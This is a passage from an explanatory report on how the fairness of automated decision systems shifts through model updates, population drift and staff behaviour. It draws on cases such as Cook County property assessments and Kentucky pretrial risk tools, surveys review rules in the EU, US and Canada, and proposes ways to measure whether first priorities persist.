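The gap has grown by 10 points, from 2 to 12. If the agency switches the population first and then the model, the population accounts for 4 points and the model for 6. If it switches the model first, the model accounts for 2 points and the population for 8. So the main cause depends on the order of the steps. The new population alone would add 4 points and the new model alone 2. The other 4 arise only when both change, because flagging more self-employed people affects group B more when more of its members are self-employed.

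Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, deal with this by averaging each cause's contribution over every possible order. This average is called the Shapley value and comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a joint gain among players. Here it gives the population 6 points and the model 4. The parts always add up to the total, but the average is only a convention for dividing the 4 points that neither cause produces alone. The work also grows quickly with the number of causes. Four causes require evaluating 16 combinations and averaging over 24 orders.

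For a particular decision, one order often makes more sense than the average. If the agency is considering going back to the old model today, it needs to know that doing so would shrink the gap by 6 points. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* examines this frozen-model comparison. A test on last year's claimants before the launch would have shown the gap increasing by only 2 points.

A population can change because different kinds of people apply, because the same kinds of people have different outcomes, or both. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) notes that economists have long split disparities in a similar way, using the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. To estimate the effect of a change in who applies, Zhang and colleagues reweight the old cases. In group B, each of last year's self-employed files would count as two (40% ÷ 20%) and every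 other file as three-quarters of one (60% ÷ 80%). Reweighting can't account for a type of claimant who was absent from last year's files.

Even with plenty of data, the figures may fit more than one explanation. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts an outcome by multiplying an input by a fixed number, φ. If the averages of the input and the outcome rise together, the model's average squared error changes by:

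(1 − φ)² × (new average² − old average²)

With φ at 0.5 and an average that rises from 2 to 4, the error grows by 3, whether the input raised the outcome or the outcome raised the input. Suppose an agency sees more late forms and more overpayments. A postal strike may have delayed the forms and so caused the overpayments, or a confusing new benefit may have caused overpayments that people then put off reporting. Analysts have to know how the data are produced before they can use the decomposition to identify the right cause.

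An operator that kept the old versions of its models and rules can rerun them to check whether a new version caused the change. To test causes outside the software, such as changes in staff or the housing market, it has to find places or periods that differ only in the suspected cause.

### One valuation model in three housing markets

Cook County, Illinois, taxes homes in proportion to the value its assessor gives them. For years the assessor valued cheaper homes at a higher share of their market price than expensive ones, so owners of cheaper homes paid tax at a higher rate. The old method used a simple statistical model for each township, followed by undocumented manual adjustments. A new assessor took office in December 2018 and later introduced a more flexible model with much more detailed location data. The county revalues a third of its territory each year and keeps those values fixed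 for three years, so the model reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023.

In *Fairness Drift*, Meng Liu used this schedule to estimate the model's effect. The outcome measure is how steeply the ratio of a home's assessed value to its sale price falls as the price rises, with both on a logarithmic scale, among homes in the same township. A slope of zero would mean that cheap and expensive homes are assessed at the same share of their price on average. In Chicago the slope was about −0.43 in 2020. With that slope, if a $150,000 home is assessed at exactly its price, a $300,000 home is assessed at about $223,000.

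The main analysis covers 176,567 sales from 2018 to 2022. Its design is a *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in places that haven't yet had the reform from the change in a place that has:

effect = (Chicago's slope after − before) − (suburbs' slope after − before)

This removes the effect of anything that moved the slopes equally across the county, such as a general rise in prices. It assumes that without the reform, Chicago's slope would have moved in parallel with the suburbs', as it roughly did in the quarters just before 2021.

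Chicago's slope rose by an average of 0.216 over the next two years, which removed about half of the over-assessment of cheaper homes. In the example above, the $300,000 home would now be assessed at about $259,000. The change appeared in the first quarter and didn't fade. Liu estimates that the change would cut the tax on a $200,000 home by about $660 a year if the whole adjustment fell on that home and none on more expensive ones. Owners of expensive homes appeal more often and win more, but the estimated rise was still 0.216 after both stages of appeal.

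Liu ran similar comparisons on all seven reassessments from 2019 to 2025:

| Reassessment | Method | Effect on slope (standard error) | Average error of the previous values when new, and of the new values |
|---|---|---|---|
| North 2019 | New assessor, earlier models | 0.002 (0.022) | 17.5%, 17.1% |
| South 2020 | New assessor, earlier models | 0.052 (0.021) | 35.7%, 26.7% |
| Chicago 2021 | New model | 0.220 (0.035) | 40.0%, 28.0% |
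| North 2022 | New model | 0.042 (0.029) | 17.1%, 15.9% |
| South 2023 | New model | 0.007 (0.033) | 26.7%, 26.7% |
| Chicago 2024 | New model | −0.051 (0.061) | 28.0%, 28.7% |
| North 2025 | New model | 0.105 (0.028) | 15.9%, 16.5% |

The Chicago 2021 figure differs slightly from 0.216 because it covers one year after the change instead of two. The model had no measurable effect on the slope when it was first used in the suburbs, in 2022 and 2023. There was less to correct in the north because values there were already fairly accurate and the slope was only about −0.22.

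The first two rows help separate the model's effect from that of the people running it. The new assessor also changed the staff and procedures, but at most a quarter of the Chicago effect appeared before the new model arrived.

The Chicago 2024 row can similarly be used to separate the effect of a rule from that of the new model. In 2021 the office had also adjusted the model's results by sorting each township's homes into fifths by predicted value and shifting each fifth towards its recent sale prices. This was meant to prevent over-assessment of cheaper homes, so it could have produced all of the 2021 improvement. The office dropped the adjustment for later years, but Chicago's 2024 values kept about seven-tenths of the improvement since 2018. The new model could therefore produce most of the gain without the adjustment, although Liu can't say how much the adjustment contributed in 2021.

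### How certain the Chicago result is

The standard errors in the table are too small because they treat the county's 38 townships as separate cases, when the county introduced the model area by area and there are only three areas. Liu's preferred test allows for this. It gives a p-value for the Chicago effect of 0.03 when the analysis accounts for neighbourhoods' racial makeup and 0.08 when it doesn't, compared with below 0.01 for both when townships are treated as separate cases. The difference between the effects in Chicago and the south is large, at 0.238, but its p-value under the same test is about 0.11.

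Liu also tested each of the three areas in turn as if it had received the model in 2021. Chicago showed the largest change, but any one of three areas has a one-in-three chance of ranking first, so this test could not have given a p-value below 0.33. The size and suddenness of the Chicago change are more convincing than any of these p-values.

The findings on race are weaker. Before the reform, homes in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents had lower assessments than equally priced homes elsewhere, because the old method pulled each home towards its neighbourhood's average. The reform reduced that difference by roughly a third, with a p-value of 0.12. Similar changes appeared at other reassessments, including one before the new model was introduced. These neighbourhoods also contain many of the cheap homes that gained most from the flatter slope, so an auditor who compared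 only equally priced homes might see the lost advantage and miss those gains.

### A gap that moved while the values stood still

The southern suburbs' slope moved from −0.46 in 2017 to −0.38 in 2020 while assessed values stayed the same, so the change is fairness drift. Prices were rising much faster in the cheapest neighbourhoods than in the most expensive ones. For example, a home assessed at $120,000 that would sell for $100,000 is over-assessed by 20%, while one assessed at $400,000 that would sell for $400,000 is assessed accurately. If the first home's price then rises by 20% and the second's by 5%, their ratios of assessed value to price become 1.00 and 0.95, and most of the inequality is gone.

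Liu separated the market's effect from the assessor's by applying the old and new values to the same year's sales, much as the benefits agency ran two models on the same claimants:

| Reassessment | Slope when the old values were new | Old values on the new year's sales | New values on the same sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| South 2020 | −0.46 | −0.38 | −0.36 |
| Chicago 2021 | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.20 |
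| South 2023 | −0.36 | −0.39 | −0.43 |
| North 2025 | −0.21 | −0.30 | −0.19 |

The difference between the first and second figures is drift, which includes any change in the mix of homes sold. The difference between the second and third is the effect of the reassessment. In the south in 2020, most of the change came from the market before the reassessment. In the north, the slope got worse between 2022 and 2025, while the new model's values were in use, and the next reassessment reversed this.

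Liu argues that the model achieved nothing in the south in 2023 partly because the market had already corrected much of the problem. The overall slopes don't show this clearly, because the south's slope just before its reassessment was −0.39, the same as Chicago's had been. The argument depends on separating the slope between neighbourhoods from the slope within them. Between neighbourhoods, the south had no over-assessment of cheaper areas left to remove (+0.05), whereas Chicago still had some (−0.12). Within neighbourhoods, both slopes were steep, at −0.74 in the south and −0.70 in Chicago. Some of that steepness is spurious, because a buyer who overpays makes a home look both expensive and under-assessed, so the ratio of assessed value to price falls as price rises even when every valuation is right on average.

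Bad timing seems to explain another part. Prices in the south's cheapest neighbourhoods rose 24% in 2021 and 19% in 2022, but only 4% in 2023. The model valued each neighbourhood at roughly the level its prices had reached, so its values were too high where prices had been rising fastest. In Chicago, prices in such places kept rising after the 2021 reassessment, and the same model left them under-assessed. Liu compares the slopes between neighbourhoods in the two areas, and attributes about half of the difference in the reassessments' effects to the slopes before reassessment and half to the slopes under the new values.

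It is less clear why the southern values became no more accurate overall. Liu built a flexible model and a simple one from the assessor's published data, and the flexible one did slightly worse in 2023, with an average error of 26.6% against 25.9%. This is only a plausible explanation, because these weren't the county's own models. The study gives fairly strong evidence that the new model, data and procedures together made Chicago's assessments fairer, but it doesn't identify which of them was responsible. The effect of drift could also be larger or smaller in another market.

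### Judges who return to old habits

Staff can reverse a change even when the software stays the same. A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of pretrial release decisions. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* examined more than one million criminal cases from the state and found that the law significantly changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly. Both effects then faded as judges returned to their earlier habits.

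A reviewer looking soon after the law might have concluded that Kentucky's courts had given release a higher priority, while one looking some years later might have concluded that the law had done little. The cause of the reversal is also debatable. Missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with releases, so some judges may have been reacting to bad results and not just returning to old habits.

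To tell whether staff behaviour has changed, an operator should compare each staff member's decisions on similar cases that had the same score and recommendation. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that some judges usually follow a tool's recommendations and others rarely do. Suppose one judge follows 90% of them and another 30%. If they hear equal numbers of cases, the court follows 60% overall. If the second judge takes on three-quarters of the cases, the figure falls to 45%, even though each judge follows the tool as often as before.

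Kentucky also offers unusually clean evidence on the effect of a rule, because it was already using a risk tool when it introduced recommendations. Agencies often introduce predictions and recommendations together, which makes their effects hard to separate, according to an article on Kentucky from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies bail decisions in the state from 2011 to 2013. Judges received recommendations in some cases but not others, while the predictions stayed the same. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40%. If judges would otherwise have been lenient in 50 of 100 such cases, the recommendation would raise that number to between 65 and 70.

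Albright thinks a recommendation may protect judges from blame when a released defendant commits a crime. If so, rewording the recommendation could change the priorities reflected in a court's decisions even if the model and the judges' own views stayed the same. Stevenson's findings suggest that the effect may not last, so the operator should measure it again after a few years.

### When a before-and-after comparison misleads

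The simplest way to look for a cause is to compare results before and after a change. This works best when the change is sudden and the periods on either side are short, as in Hausman's study of ICE. Such comparisons can go wrong in several ways.

A before-and-after comparison over a long period mixes in the effects of whatever else was happening. The new model's values were slightly less even than the ones they replaced, but the southern suburbs' slope improved slightly between 2017 and 2023, from −0.46 to −0.43. Someone who compared only those two years might attribute the improvement to the model.

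Operators also tend to act after an unusually bad result. If an agency's gap is normally about 5 points but chance pushes it to 9 one year, it will probably be close to 5 the next year whatever the agency does. If the agency retrains the system in between, the retraining will seem to have narrowed the gap even if it had no effect.

The fading in Kentucky is a problem of a different kind, because the answer depends on how long after the change the reviewer looks.

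A comparison group solves the first problem only if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. By the time the new model reached southern Cook County, every other area already had it, so Liu had to compare the south with those areas, one of which was revalued again during the study. The estimates stayed close to zero with several choices of comparison group, which makes this weakness less worrying.

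Operators that plan ahead can identify causes more reliably by introducing a new version office by office, in random order if possible, so that the offices still waiting show what would have happened without it. To measure the effect of a recommendation, they can show it in a random half of cases. If neither is possible, they can compare people just above and just below a cut-point. These people have almost the same risk but get different recommendations, so a sudden difference in decisions most likely comes from the recommendation. The result applies only near the cut-point, and it is unreliable if staff adjust the inputs to move people across it.

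| Cause | Comparison that isolates it | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The population moved | Frozen model and old rules, run on old and new cases | Runnable frozen model, the old rules, and the inputs for both sets of cases |
| The model changed | Frozen and current models on the same new cases, with the same rules | Runnable copies of both models, and outcomes that include some random checks |
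| A rule or cut-point changed | The same scores run through both sets of rules. For the effect on staff, offices that changed early against those that changed late, or cases on either side of a cut-point | Every version of the rules with its dates, exact scores, the recommendation shown and the final decision |
| Staff behaviour changed | Similar cases with the same score and recommendation in different periods, for each member of staff | Who decided each case, how the office assigned cases, and each override with its reason |

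These comparisons can fail if the operator changes several things at once. Suppose an agency launches a new model, moves a cut-point and retrains its caseworkers on the same day. Replaying old cases can still separate the effect of the model from that of the cut-point, but it can't show whether caseworkers now decide differently because of their training or because of what they see on the screen. The agency could find out by moving the training to another month or starting it in half of the offices.

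## Deciding whether a changed system may stay in use

Once an operator has measured an update's effects and found their likely cause, it can accept the new version, correct it, roll back to the old one, or withdraw the system. The choice depends on how much harm the operator is willing to risk, which it should decide before seeing any results.

### Failing to find harm

Suppose the benefits agency worries that a new model will lead staff to check more of the 1,750 correct files in group B. It sets a decision margin of 2 percentage points, or 35 families. It then compares three possible updates with the current model:

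| Update | Estimated rise in the share of correct files checked | 95% interval | Did the test find harm? | Is any harm below the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 points | −0.8 to 1.6 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0.4 points | −3.1 to 3.9 | No | Unclear |
| 3 | 1.1 points | 0.4 to 1.8 | Yes | Yes |

An agency that only looks for evidence of harm would accept the first two updates and reject the third. An agency that uses the margin would accept the first and third but hold back the second, which might add needless checks on as many as 68 families. Medical researchers use the same reasoning in *non-inferiority* trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than the existing one by more than a set amount.

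The two rules also create opposite incentives. If an update passes whenever nobody finds significant harm, the operator does best by testing it on very few cases, because small samples rarely reveal significant harm. If the operator has to show that any harm is below the margin, testing fewer cases makes the update less likely to pass.

The operator should apply the margin when comparing the updated model with the frozen model, as well as with the version just before the update. If each January's refit adds 1.5 points, every refit can pass a 2-point margin against the previous version, but after four years the total difference from the frozen model is 6 points, or 105 families.

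### Who should set the margin

The margin reflects a priority, because it is the amount of extra harm to one group that the agency will accept in return for a better model. It should therefore be set by the people accountable for the policy, after hearing from those the system affects, and not by the team that built the update, which has an interest in seeing it pass. Analysts can help by working out whether the agency has enough cases to test the margin.

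The margin also has to be small compared with the protection it is meant to keep. In the earlier example, the agency's limit cut needless checks on group B from 300 to 150. An update could undo that whole reduction and still pass if the margin were 150, but could undo less than a quarter of it if the margin were 35.

### Why accuracy alone can't decide

Overall accuracy can stay the same while errors move from one group to another. If a new model makes 100 fewer mistakes among the agency's 8,000 group A files and 100 more among its 2,000 group B files, accuracy doesn't change, but the error rate falls by 1.25 percentage points in group A and rises by 5 in group B. Narla describes a hypothetical lender whose dashboard shows steady accuracy after a refit while the fairness gap grows past the level that would have blocked the launch. The unstable predictions that Bilionis and colleagues found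 in their diabetes study didn't always show up in the overall performance figures either.

If an operator waits for accuracy to fall before reviewing a system, the review may come too late. An update that raises accuracy may still leave a minority worse off, so a rise in accuracy isn't enough reason to approve it. A fall in accuracy isn't always a reason to reject an update either, because the operator may have chosen to give up some accuracy, for example by dropping a sensitive variable.

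### Accept, correct, roll back or withdraw

Accepting an update is straightforward if every measure on the list stays within its margin. The operator should still record the new version in as much detail as the first.

Correction makes sense when the operator knows the cause of a gap, such as a penalty omitted from the training script. It is riskier as a general response to gaps. Narla's adjustment of cut-points narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases where the groups' rates of positive predictions had differed by more than 20 percentage points, but widened it in three of the four cases where they had differed by less than 5. Four cases is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to correct small gaps automatically. The operator should also test any correction on fresh cases, since a correction tuned on the test cases will usually perform better on them than on others.

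To roll back, the operator needs a runnable copy of the old version, which a customer that rents a model usually won't have. The old version must also still suit current cases and law. Rolling back doesn't undo decisions the new version has already made, so the operator has to find the people affected and review their cases.

If no available version is acceptable, the operator has to withdraw the system, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check. Staff usually make the decisions instead, and the operator should measure their decisions for fairness gaps too.

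When the result is inconclusive, keeping the old version while collecting more cases is a sensible default, but it isn't always safe. In the diabetes study, a model that was never updated had larger fairness gaps than one retrained on all past data. It also ranked a high-risk week above a low-risk one less often, 59 to 62% of the time compared with 64 to 65% for the retrained model.

### What the rules require after a change

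Five sets of rules show how differently lawmakers and regulators decide when a system needs another look:

| Rules | What triggers a review | What the review covers | What can change without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a change of purpose | The act's requirements for high-risk systems | Changes planned and documented in the first assessment |
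| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A significant change outside an approved plan | Safety and effectiveness | Changes that follow the plan and pass its tests |
| New York City's hiring law | A year since the last audit | Selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity | Anything, until the next audit |
| Canada's federal directive | A scheduled review, or a change in what the system does or covers | The system's likely effects on people | Minor maintenance, such as security patches |
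| Colorado's 2026 law | None, though a material update requires a notice | Nothing | Anything, if the developer gives any notice due |

The EU's AI Act has the most elaborate of these rules, but they don't apply yet. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, amendments made in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the act lists, which include hiring, education and law enforcement. The rules will apply to AI in regulated products, such as machinery, from August 2028.

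Under the act, a high-risk system needs a new *conformity assessment* after a "substantial modification", to check that it meets the act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body, as the European Commission's *Article 43* sets out.

It is unclear which changes count as substantial. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, works through the case of a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants. Using the system to judge current staff for promotion, with new data and a new video feature, would probably count. CERRE finds three smaller changes harder to classify:

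- retraining on the latest twelve months of applications, which may shift accuracy between groups
- lowering the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings page
- using the system for every job the company advertises, instead of only entry-level ones

The Commission was still preparing guidelines on this in June 2026. The history of the US detention tool suggests that the guidelines should cover cut-points, because changing one on a settings page can alter more decisions than introducing a new model.

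The act's definition covers changes that affect compliance, while the European Commission's Recital 128, part of the act's explanatory preamble, refers to changes that "may affect" it. An operator that hasn't measured what a refit did to each group can't rule out an effect, so the refit seems to count under the recital but not clearly under the definition.

A change to one system can also affect another. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set the alarm levels on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its model within its approved plan, so no new assessment is due. The ward alarms may then work less well, although nobody has changed them. The European Commission's *Article 72* addresses part of this problem by requiring providers to monitor performance throughout a system's life, including its interaction with other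 AI systems where relevant. But as *Fairness Drift* points out, the article doesn't specify what result should trigger a review. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

One of the 2026 amendments should make group comparisons easier. The act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends this permission to organisations that use such systems, provided the processing is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place.

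The FDA comes closest to using a decision margin. A manufacturer of a medical device that contains AI can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, the results they must achieve, and their risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Bilionis and colleagues note that few approved AI devices report any retraining after launch, so there is little experience of how well these plans work.

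Canada's directive requires federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before launching a system. This questionnaire rates the system's likely effects on people, and a higher rating brings stricter duties. Departments must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Retraining that keeps the same functions but shifts errors towards one group could easily leave the questionnaire answers unchanged.

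Colorado has moved away from requiring reviews. Its 2024 act required an impact assessment at launch, every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces that act and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It requires developers to tell their customers about any "material update" (one likely to affect the system's outputs, performance or stated purpose in a way that matters for its use), but it doesn't require anyone to test whether the update made the system less fair.

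The new law lets someone who is refused a loan or a job ask which version of the system the company used and request a human review. Developers must keep version numbers and change logs for at least three years. But three years is short for a system that may run for twenty, and the law doesn't require anyone to keep a runnable copy. A company that builds a system only for its own use has the duties of a user but not those of a developer.

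Courts sometimes set their own triggers for review. SafeRent, a US company that scores prospective tenants, agreed in a 2024 settlement to have a third party validate any new score before using it. A change in the housing market would not trigger this validation. In *Fairness Drift*, Meng Liu uses the drift in southern Cook County to argue that such changes should prompt audits. A regulator could require an audit whenever housing prices in the cheapest and most expensive areas have diverged by a set amount. This would catch fairness drift but miss an operator that changed its priorities in a stable market, so the other triggers would still be needed.

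### New York's audits in practice

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools. An employer that uses one to screen candidates must have had it independently audited within the past year and must publish a summary of the audit. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of white applicants, the highest rate of any group, and 20% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.5. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish this figure and keep using the tool, though it may still face a discrimination claim under other laws.

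Few employers seem to publish anything. A team led by Lucas Wright at Cornell University had 155 students check 391 employers for the required documents, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer whose tool has a poor ratio has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover it.

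The city has done little to check whether companies comply. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The small number of published audits therefore can't show whether annual auditing makes hiring tools fairer.

### Meta's housing advertisements

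The US Department of Justice accused Meta of discrimination in how its software chose which users saw housing advertisements. In a 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to build a system that compares the people who could have seen an advertisement with those who did. If women make up 50% of the first group and 62% of the second, the difference is 12 percentage points.

The settlement required that, by the end of 2023, this difference be no more than 10 points for 91.7% of the housing advertisements covered when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. Meta reported to an independent reviewer every four months, and a court oversaw the agreement until June 2026.

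Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by buying real advertisements. In results published in 2025, they found that it reduced the differences between groups but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. They also criticise the settlement for counting views instead of people, because Meta could improve its figures by showing an advertisement several times to the same few women.

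The targets seem to have changed what the software did, and no one has shown that New York's audits did the same. One company under a court order is a poor guide to thousands of employers, but the comparison suggests that a numerical target and an outside reviewer achieve more than publication alone. Reducing the difference between groups does less good, though, if both groups see fewer housing advertisements.

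### Does frequent review delay useful updates?

Reviews take time, and the delay can harm people. If an update would spare ten families a month a needless check, a six-month review means 60 needless checks. Operators may also respond to a strict rule by updating less often. The old model then becomes more outdated, and people miss several good updates in order to avoid a bad one.

This is a good argument against repeating a full assessment after every change, but smaller checks are still justified. Running recent cases through the old and new versions is quick if the operator has kept both and knows the outcomes. A review can also concentrate on what changed. CERRE notes that the EU's general guidance on product rules doesn't require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. An operator can fix an urgent fault at once and review the fix afterwards, or try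 an update in a few offices while waiting for more results. Scheduled reviews, such as the yearly reviews of PATTERN, the federal prison tool, can catch changes that nobody reported.

Plans approved in advance can remove most of the delay, but their value depends heavily on how broadly the operator writes them. CERRE notes that providers can make a strategic choice about the breadth of the first assessment, since a broader one leaves fewer later changes that need a new assessment. If the benefits agency's plan had only specified "regular retraining on new data", the refit that lost the €60 penalty would have complied. A better plan would allow refits that keep the same target label and constraints, as long as the share of group B's correct files that are checked stays within 2 points of the frozen model's. Any other refit would need a review before the agency used it.

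## Testing the general claim that first priorities persist

Studies of single systems can't show whether first priorities usually persist in automated decision systems. Testing that general claim requires a wording that evidence could contradict. "The first version still matters" is too hard to contradict, because some trace of the first version will nearly always turn up in later ones. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, similarly complains that the term "path dependence" often means little more than that history matters.

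The claim that first priorities persist is testable only if it specifies how much of a priority must remain and for how long. One testable claim is that at least half of the difference in priority between two systems at launch remains after three new versions.

### Average change and order stability

Priorities can persist in two senses. *Average change* is a shift in all systems taken together, for example if they all move towards efficiency. *Order stability* means that the systems that began fairer than others remain fairer than others. Suppose five benefits agencies launch systems with different implied weights on sparing a minority group one needless check:

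| Agency | At launch | Later, if all drift together | Later, if each goes its own way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €100 | €50 | €40 |
| 2 | €80 | €40 | €100 |
| 3 | €60 | €30 | €60 |
| 4 | €40 | €20 | €20 |
| 5 | €20 | €10 | €80 |
| Average | €60 | €30 | €60 |
| Correlation with launch | | 1 | 0 |

A correlation of 1 means the agencies have kept their relative positions exactly, and 0 means their launch positions no longer help to predict their later ones. A pressure on all agencies, such as a national budget cut, can halve every weight without changing the agencies' order. Local decisions can move agencies in different directions, so that the original order is lost even though the average weight stays the same.

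Psychologists have long measured changes in a group's average separately from changes in its members' relative positions. Nguyen, Syed and DeYoung (2022), in *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits*, followed 259 US students for about a year and a half. Their average scores hardly changed, but their positions relative to one another changed much more.

The correlation also doesn't show how widely the systems differ. When all the weights halve, the difference between the first and last agencies falls from €80 to €40, but the correlation is still 1. A study should therefore report the spread as well as the order.

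### What four theories predict

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organisations keep features of the period in which they began, an idea now called *imprinting*. If imprinting applies to decision systems, those launched in the same period should still resemble one another years later. A system's first version should also help to predict its third, even after taking the second into account.

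In the narrower sense that Pierson prefers, path dependence means that each step in one direction makes another step the same way more likely, because switching gets harder. Pierson illustrates it with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first draw moves the share of red balls from 50% to 67% or 33%, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. The final mix could be almost anything, but it settles early. In a decision system, each form, staff target or batch of training data that depends on the current version would act like another ball of the same colour. Path dependence therefore predicts that priorities change most in the first few updates and less as the system ages.

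In 1940 another sociologist, Robert Merton, described how officials can come to treat following a rule as a goal in itself, when the rule was only a means to another goal. His idea, *displacement of goals*, predicts that labels and thresholds outlast the aims behind them. An old rule can also have new effects, as France's €600 threshold did when benefits rose with inflation, so the study has to measure the rule and its effects separately.

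The fourth theory comes from the philosophy of technology. In *Value Change and Technological Design*, van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023) distinguish five kinds of value change. A new value can emerge, or an existing one can become relevant to a technology. A value can also change in priority, in meaning, or in the design requirements that engineers derive from it. For example, car designers first concentrated on protecting the people inside, then gradually gave more attention to cyclists and pedestrians, which is a change in priority. On this account, priorities should change after new information, experience or laws. If every operator responds similarly, the average priority across operators will shift, but their ranking relative to one another may stay the same.

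Van de Poel (2022) argues in *Understanding value change* that no general law governs value change, though similar mechanisms can appear in several cases. One of these mechanisms can keep a priority in place after everyone has privately rejected it, because each person thinks the others still support it. An agency where this happened would keep the same priorities for years, then perhaps change them suddenly once staff learned what their colleagues thought.

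| Theory | Average priority | Order of systems | Most distinctive sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprinting | Reflects when the systems began | Stable | The first version helps predict the third, even after allowing for the second |
| Path dependence | Could settle anywhere | More stable as systems age | Each update changes less than the one before |
| Displacement of goals | Moves as old rules have new effects | Stable for rules, less so for effects | Rules outlast the stated aims |
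| Value change | Moves after outside events | Stable if operators respond alike | Changes cluster after new laws or information |

These four theories can all be partly right, and some of their predictions overlap. A stable order of priorities would, on its own, fit any of them, so the last column is the most useful for telling them apart.

### Designing the study

Researchers should list the systems when they launch, before anyone knows which will last. They need at least three versions of each, counting every refit, extension or rebuild as a new version. When someone reuses a score for another purpose, researchers should record the new system as a separate branch, since several systems can be built from the same score.

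The main measure has to work for different kinds of system. One option is the share of the best achievable result that the operator gives up for fairness. The benefits agency that limited needless checks gave up €30,000 of a possible €560,000, or 5.4%. The same share could be calculated for a lender, although comparing two benefits agencies will be more informative than comparing an agency with a lender. Researchers should calculate it the same way for every version of a system.

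They also need a dated record of each change and its reason. Counting versions can give a very different impression from counting years. An agency that refits its model every January reaches its third version after two years, while France's family benefits agency took about nine years to reach its third.

Simulation could help researchers decide which changes are most worth recording. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulates a system together with its surroundings, many times for each combination of settings, and ranks the settings by their effect on long-term fairness. Its applications are lending, opioid risk scores and predictive policing. Researchers could also create artificial systems whose priorities fade at a known rate, and check that their analysis finds that rate.

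### Why two versions aren't enough

Call the share of a difference in priority that survives one new version the *carry-over*. If it is 90%, then 81% of the difference remains after two new versions and 73% after three. Half remains after about 6.6:

versions until half remains = log 0.5 ÷ log 0.9 ≈ 6.6

Measurement error makes priorities look much less durable than this. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in a measure that comes from real differences between systems, with the rest due to noise. With a reliability of 0.7 and a true carry-over of 0.9, the correlation between neighbouring versions is:

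0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63

A correlation of 0.63 between two versions could come from priorities that never change but are measured poorly, or from priorities that fade fast and are measured perfectly. Two versions are not enough to distinguish these cases. Reading 0.63 as the carry-over from one version to the next assumes perfect measurement, and implies that half of any difference disappears after 1.5 versions.

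A third version solves this, because noise lowers every correlation by the same factor while real change accumulates. The correlation between versions two apart is:

0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.567

Dividing 0.567 by 0.63 cancels the 0.7 and recovers the true carry-over of 0.9.

The sociologist David Heise published this method in 1969. Valera, in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, sets out the general formulas, in which r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second versions, and so on:

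- carry-over from the first to the second = r₁₃ ÷ r₂₃
- carry-over from the second to the third = r₁₃ ÷ r₁₂
- reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ ÷ r₁₃

The two carry-overs can differ, so comparing them tests for path dependence. If r₁₂ were 0.56, r₂₃ 0.63 and r₁₃ 0.504, the carry-over would have risen from 0.8 to 0.9, as expected if the system were settling down.

Free software can do the calculation, but its default settings need checking. The *heise* function uses the first, middle and last rounds of data unless the user specifies others, according to its R Documentation page. For a system with nine versions, each step would then cover four updates, so a carry-over of 0.9 per version would appear as 0.66.

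### What the method assumes

Heise's formulas depend on several assumptions, and decision systems could easily break them.

The measure has to be equally reliable for every version. Valera also describes a later model by Wiley and Wiley, which assumes only that the amount of noise stays the same. This assumption suits systems that grow more alike over time, because the same amount of noise then makes up a larger share of the variation.

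Measurement errors must also be independent from one version to the next. If researchers test all the versions on one batch of cases, any oddity in that batch affects every result and looks like persistence. Each version should get its own random batch from a common pool of cases. When researchers compare a frozen model with its successor, however, using the same cases makes the comparison more precise.

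The third assumption is that each version depends on earlier ones only through the version just before it. Imprinting would violate this assumption because the first version would still directly influence later ones. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* (1999) shows that even minor departures from step-by-step change can badly distort the reliability estimate.

Finally, a correlation of 0.9 means that 90% of the difference remains only if the systems still differ as widely as before. In the example where all five weights halved, every difference also halved, even though the correlation was 1.

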